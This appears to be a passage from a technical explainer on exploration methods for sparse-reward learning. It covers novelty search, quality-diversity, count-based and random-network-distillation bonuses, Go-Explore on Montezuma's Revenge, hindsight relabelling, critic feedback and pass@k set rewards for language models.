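Rewarding novelty helps here because a robot that stops in an unexplored corridor can get past the walls on the way there, and a small change to its network may take it further. Lehman and Stanley call such behaviours stepping stones. Novelty search rewards them whether or not they lead to the goal.

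Novelty search fails when new behaviour is too easy to produce. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and search using the distance score solved it in 2. A robot outside the maze can always stop somewhere new without learning anything about the maze.

### How the behaviour measure guides the search

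Novelty search doesn't use the location of the goal, but a designer who measures final positions has already built in the assumption that the solution depends on where the robot stops. The 20-switch lock shows how much the choice of measure can matter. If the measure is the setting itself, every untried setting is new, and the search can at best avoid repeats. If it is the number of correct switches, which can't be computed without the combination, selection for novelty pushes the population towards both extremes, none right and all right, and soon opens the lock.

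*Quality Diversity* (2016) calls a behaviour measure *aligned* if finding new behaviours tends to lead to higher fitness. A robot's final position is aligned in an enclosed maze, because a robot that keeps reaching new places eventually reaches the exit. The number of legs on a simulated creature isn't aligned with how well it walks.

Lehman and Stanley tested several measures in the hard maze. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, 11 of 40 runs succeeded, because positions in quite different parts of the maze counted as the same. Dividing the maze into a grid of 16 squares still worked, though it took about 117,000 robots on average, three times as many as with exact positions. Recording a robot's position 200 times along its route did not significantly worsen performance. So the amount of detail mattered less than whether the measure distinguished the stepping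 stones.

According to *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019), researchers nearly always choose the measure by hand to suit the task. Paolo's TAXONS method instead learns the measure from the robot's observations. It worked in three environments, but the designer still had to decide when in each run to take the observation.

A measure can also reward variety that has little to do with the task. In *Novelty Producing Synaptic Plasticity*, Yaman, Iacca and colleagues (2020) evolved rules that change a robot's neural network after each failed attempt. In their mazes, the robot had to press a button to open a door and then reach the goal in the next room. They scored each rule by how many of 500 attempts followed a new route, counting button presses as part of the route. The evolved rules produced far more new routes than random search. But a robot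 can keep finding new routes without getting any closer to the goal, because even a small room contains an enormous number of them.

### Keeping different kinds of solution

In the medium maze, novelty search also produced smaller successful networks, with an average of 25 connections compared with 67 for the distance score. Time may explain part of that gap, because the networks gain connections as evolution proceeds and the distance score took three times as long.

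In another experiment, Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a two-legged walking robot. Controllers evolved with novelty search walked 4.0 metres on average, while those selected for distance walked 2.9. About 80% of novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait. More than 40% of the distance runs ended with controllers that took fewer than four steps, because lunging forward and falling covers more distance at first than a clumsy attempt at stepping. Novelty search stops rewarding a fall once enough similar ones have occurred.

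*Quality-diversity* methods keep the best candidate of each behavioural type. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes MAP-Elites, which divides the range of behaviours into cells and returns a map of the best candidate found for each. For robot designs, a cell might hold robots of a certain height and weight. The method starts with random candidates and places each in its cell. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, mutates the candidate there, and tests the result. The new candidate goes into the cell for its type if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate.

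With an all-or-nothing reward, every attempt in the map scores 0 until one succeeds, so the map records only which behaviours the search can produce. It can still help, because the next parent is equally likely to come from any filled cell, even one whose behaviour mutation rarely produces. After the first success, the map can keep a successful attempt in each cell, so a common shortcut can't displace a rare genuine solution if the behaviour measure puts them in different cells.

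Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites often finds a better single solution than conventional searches, in experiments they describe as preliminary. *Quality Diversity* notes that most applications use measures that aren't aligned with quality and rely heavily on the quality score to improve candidates. An all-or-nothing reward gives every failure the same score, so it can't guide improvement among them, and the choice of measure matters more.

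Novelty search doesn't select for better solutions once it has found one. Segal and Sipper (2022), in *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution*, used a maze in which a robot lost one point per time step, up to 500 points if it never escaped. Once one robot had escaped, others that stopped at the exit were no longer novel, so novelty search did little to favour faster ones. Their method selects some parents for novelty and the rest for reward. The share selected for novelty grows when the reward stops improving and shrinks when it rises. The combined method kept improving slightly after novelty search alone had levelled off. Paolo's SERENE method explores by novelty and starts a local reward-based search wherever it finds a reward.

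### Bonuses for unfamiliar states

Reinforcement learning can reward novelty at every step of an attempt. A *count-based bonus* gives the learner more reward for states it has seldom visited:

$$r^+(s) = r(s) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}},$$

where r(s) is the task's reward, N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. As the bonus fades, the task's own reward determines more of the result.

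Suppose that in the earlier task of 20 steps with two choices each, a wrong choice ends the attempt. A learner that returns to the farthest step it has reached and takes the untried choice there makes each mistake only once, so it finishes within 21 attempts. The learner can't find its mistakes this way on the lock, because setting a switch wrongly doesn't end the attempt. All 1,024 settings of the first ten switches are equally unfamiliar at first, and a bonus for unfamiliar settings would send the learner through all of them.

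In a video game, the exact same screen may hardly ever appear twice, so plain counts say little. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues replaced them with *pseudo-counts*. A model estimates the probability ρ of a screen, trains on it once more, and gives a new estimate ρ′. Treating these as the frequencies N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1) gives

$$N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

If the estimate rises from 2% to 2.97%, the pseudo-count is about 2. Seeing a familiar screen again changes the estimate much less, so its pseudo-count is higher.

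*Random network distillation*, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids estimating probabilities. It uses a neural network f with random weights that never change, and trains a second network $\hat{f}$ to predict its output on the screens the agent sees. The bonus is the prediction error:

$$b(s) = \lVert \hat{f}(s) - f(s) \rVert^2.$$

The error falls on familiar screens because the second network has trained on similar ones, and stays high on unfamiliar ones.

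An earlier type of bonus rewarded an agent for failing to predict what would happen next. Such an agent could get stuck watching random static on a television, since it could never predict the next image. Random network distillation reduces this problem because its target depends only on the current screen and contains no randomness, but it can still distract an agent in other ways. Burda and colleagues describe an agent that jumped back and forth over a deadly skull after it had collected the rewards it knew how to reach. These encounters were still unfamiliar because the agent had rarely survived them before.

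A bonus can also produce nonzero advantages in GRPO when every attempt in a group fails, if some failures are more novel than others. The update then makes the more novel attempts more likely, whether or not they lead towards a solution.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test of these methods. The player earns no points until they reach a key worth 100, which requires climbing ladders, crossing a rope and jumping over a skull. One wrong jump can be fatal. In 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-learning system, which combines Q-learning with a neural network, reached at least three quarters of a human tester's score on 29 of 49 Atari games but scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge.

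| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning (2015) | 0 |
| Deep Q-learning with pseudo-counts (2017 version) | about 3,700 |
| Average human | about 4,750 |
| Random network distillation (2018) | about 8,150 |
| Go-Explore, using only the screen (2019) | more than 43,000 |
| Go-Explore, using game information (2019) | more than 650,000 |

Bellemare and colleagues' agent explored 15 rooms in 50 million frames with the bonus and two without it. Burda and colleagues' agent, which used random network distillation, found up to 22 of the first level's 24 rooms, but it trained on about two billion frames. The same agent averaged about 2,500 points without the bonus, so the bonus accounts for only part of the improvement over 2015.

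Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues built Go-Explore to fix two weaknesses of exploration bonuses, which they call *detachment* and *derailment*. Detachment happens when an agent uses up the bonus along a route, turns to another area, and forgets how to get back to where it stopped. Derailment happens when the random actions that help an agent explore also stop it from returning to a distant place. If an agent acts randomly 1% of the time, it has only a 0.7% chance of completing a 500-action route without a random move.

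Go-Explore therefore returns first and explores afterwards. It shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image and treats screens with the same image as one cell. For each cell, it stores a saved state of the game and the actions that led there. It then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a stored cell, with a preference for those it has seldom visited.
2. Restore the saved game, without any random actions on the way.
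3. Take random actions from there for a while.
4. Store any new cells, and replace the route to an old cell if the new route scores higher or is shorter with the same score.

The exploration phase produces a list of actions that works only if the game repeats exactly. Go-Explore then trains a neural network to cope with random variation. It uses the backward method that Salimans and Chen had applied to a human demonstration, but takes its demonstrations from the exploration phase.

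The score of 650,000 also required information about the player's position, room, level and keys, which Go-Explore used to define cells and choose among them. This game knowledge guides the search in the same way as a good behaviour measure. The table's comparison is also unequal, because the earlier methods couldn't restore saved games. A later version of Go-Explore doesn't need saved states, but it has to train a policy to return to a chosen cell.

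### Treating a failure as a success at another goal

*Hindsight experience replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) requires tasks in which the goal can vary. The policy receives both the goal and the current state as input. After a failed attempt, the method stores the attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with a state the attempt reached as the goal. The learner trains on both versions.

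In the bit-flipping task, suppose the row starts at 0000 and the target is 1011. The agent flips bits 2, 4, 2 and 1, passing through 0100, 0101 and 0001 to finish at 1001. Each step earns −1 because the row never matches the target. If the method changes the target to 1001, the last flip earns 0 instead, because the row now matches. This gives the agent an example in which flipping bit 1 was right when the row was 0001 and the target was 1001. After many such examples with different targets, it can learn to flip any bit that differs from the target.

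Andrychowicz and colleagues found that deep Q-learning solved the task for rows of at most 13 bits without relabelling, but easily solved it for rows of 50 bits with relabelling. A 13-bit row has 8,192 settings, so an agent flipping bits at random reaches the target once in several hundred attempts. A 50-bit row has about $10^{15}$ settings, so an agent trained without relabelling would almost never reach the target.

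The robot arm showed the same contrast. Without relabelling, the learner failed to push a box, slide a puck or pick up a box, and a count-based bonus helped only a little with sliding. With relabelling, it learned all three tasks, but it failed again when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing reward with distance-based rewards. They suggest that distance-based rewards discourage the arm from touching an object at all, because clumsy early contact often moves the object the wrong way.

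Relabelling works only if the failed attempt achieved something that could itself have been a goal, and if learning to reach that goal helps the agent reach the original one. A lock with a hidden, fixed combination fails the second condition. Replaying a wrong setting as if it were the combination teaches the agent how to set the switches, which it can already do, but not which setting opens the lock.

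A wrong proof fails the first condition, because it doesn't establish its conclusion or any other statement that depends on the false step. The steps before the mistake may prove a weaker statement, which could serve as a new goal, but the whole proof remains invalid. A solution that reaches 116 when the answer is 117 can count as a success only if someone finds a problem that its reasoning correctly solves.

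Some relabelled successes are also uninformative or misleading. If an arm never touches the box, relabelling treats the box's starting position as the goal, and the learner gains no information about pushing. If a lucky bounce carried the box somewhere, relabelling makes the push look more reliable than it was.

### Written feedback on failed attempts

A language model can read a description of its mistake, which contains much more information than a score of 0. In May 2026, Singh and colleagues published a method for training with such feedback. A solver writes a first answer, a critic reads the problem and the answer and comments on them, and the solver tries again. The verifier gives the second answer a 1 or a 0, and this reward trains both the solver and the critic. The critic therefore learns to write comments that help the solver succeed, and these may not be the most accurate comments.

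The next table shows the accuracy of one-billion-parameter Llama models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The first-answer column is the final accuracy minus the reported gain.

| Training | First answer | Answer after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 25.8% | 35.4% |
| Critic only | 29.2% | 38.0% |
| Solver only, with a fixed instruction to think again | 32.2% | 39.6% |
| Both models together | 35.2% | 46.6% |

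Plain GRPO reached 36.6% with a single answer, so the new method's first answers were no better. The new method's advantage came from the critic's help and a second try. The critic's feedback led the solver to correct 21.2% of its answers, but the net gain was only 11.4 points, so the feedback must also have led it to change about 9.8% from right to wrong.

Further rounds of feedback added little. A different model's score rose from 62.4% to 70.2% after one comment and to 71.6% after two, then fell slightly. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 6.7% to 13.3%, or from two problems to four.

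On MBPP, the new method reached high accuracy within 400 steps, before plain GRPO had left its long zero-reward phase. But some of the model's attempts succeeded even under plain GRPO. If none of the critic's comments led to a correct second answer, the solver and the critic would both receive only zero rewards. Feedback therefore helps a stalled run only if it leads to at least an occasional success.

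### Rewarding a set of attempts

Another approach gives the reward to a set of k attempts, which scores 1 if any of them succeeds. For a task with pass rate p, the average reward is pass@k, and its gradient is

$$\nabla\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

For a single task, this gradient points in the same direction as the ordinary one, but across tasks it gives hard ones more weight. With k = 8, it multiplies the ordinary gradient by about 7.5 at a pass rate of 1% and by about 0.06 at 50%.

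The change of weight can preserve variety across tasks. In the earlier example where method A solves 60% of tasks and method B the other 40%, the best policy for single attempts always uses A, while the best policy for sets of eight uses A about 51% of the time. The second policy solves 99.6% of tasks within eight attempts, but its single-attempt success rate is 50% instead of 60%. If every set fails, however, the gradient estimate contains no information about the task, and training with set rewards also stayed at zero on the large star graphs.

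*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, September 2026) uses a set reward to train a model that suggests ideas. A seven-billion-parameter model lists up to ten concepts for a mathematics problem, such as drawing a tree diagram or tracking the probability of each state. A 32-billion-parameter model, which isn't trained, then makes 128 attempts, divided among the concepts. The list earns 1 if any attempt succeeds. In another version, it earns the success rate of its best concept, so the list earns more for a concept that works reliably than for one that worked once.

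Labiad and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 problems that the large model had failed in all of 128 attempts.

| Help given to the large model | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23% | 19.0% |
| Ten general hints | 0.32% | 22.6% |
| Concepts from the untrained small model | 0.77% | 28.9% |
| Concepts from the large model itself | 0.82% | 33.8% |
| Small model trained on any success | 1.48% | 35.3% |
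| Small model trained on its best concept's success rate | 2.18% | 39.2% |

Even without help, 128 new attempts solved almost a fifth of these problems. The content of the concepts matters, since pass@128 was only 23.9% when each problem received concepts meant for another problem.

Trying several concepts also spreads the risk of choosing a bad one. Suppose one concept in ten raises the pass rate to 5% and the others are useless. Spending all 128 attempts on one concept at random solves about 10% of problems, while dividing them among all ten solves about 48%. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is 0.5% either way. In the experiment, moving from one concept to ten likewise raised pass@128 from 22.7% to 39.8% and left pass@1 almost unchanged.

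Such results depend heavily on the baseline. Labiad and colleagues repeated an earlier concept-based method and found that its advantage largely vanished once ordinary sampling used settings that allow more variety. They used those settings for their own baseline. Their trained concepts also raised the pass@128 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 26.2% to 34.3%.

Training takes a lot of computing because the small model writes eight lists of concepts per problem, and scoring them takes 1,024 attempts by the large model and 1,024 judgments of the answers. If the concepts don't raise a pass rate of 0.1%, all eight lists score 0 in about 36% of cases, as often as 1,024 ordinary attempts would all fail. Performance levelled off after a few hundred steps, and training on the best concept's success rate eventually became unstable. Training the small model to answer directly worked less well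 than training it to suggest concepts, but this comparison doesn't show whether training the large model itself would have achieved more with the same amount of computing. The experiments also cover only mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter model itself judged whether final answers matched the known ones, so a success could still rest on faulty reasoning.
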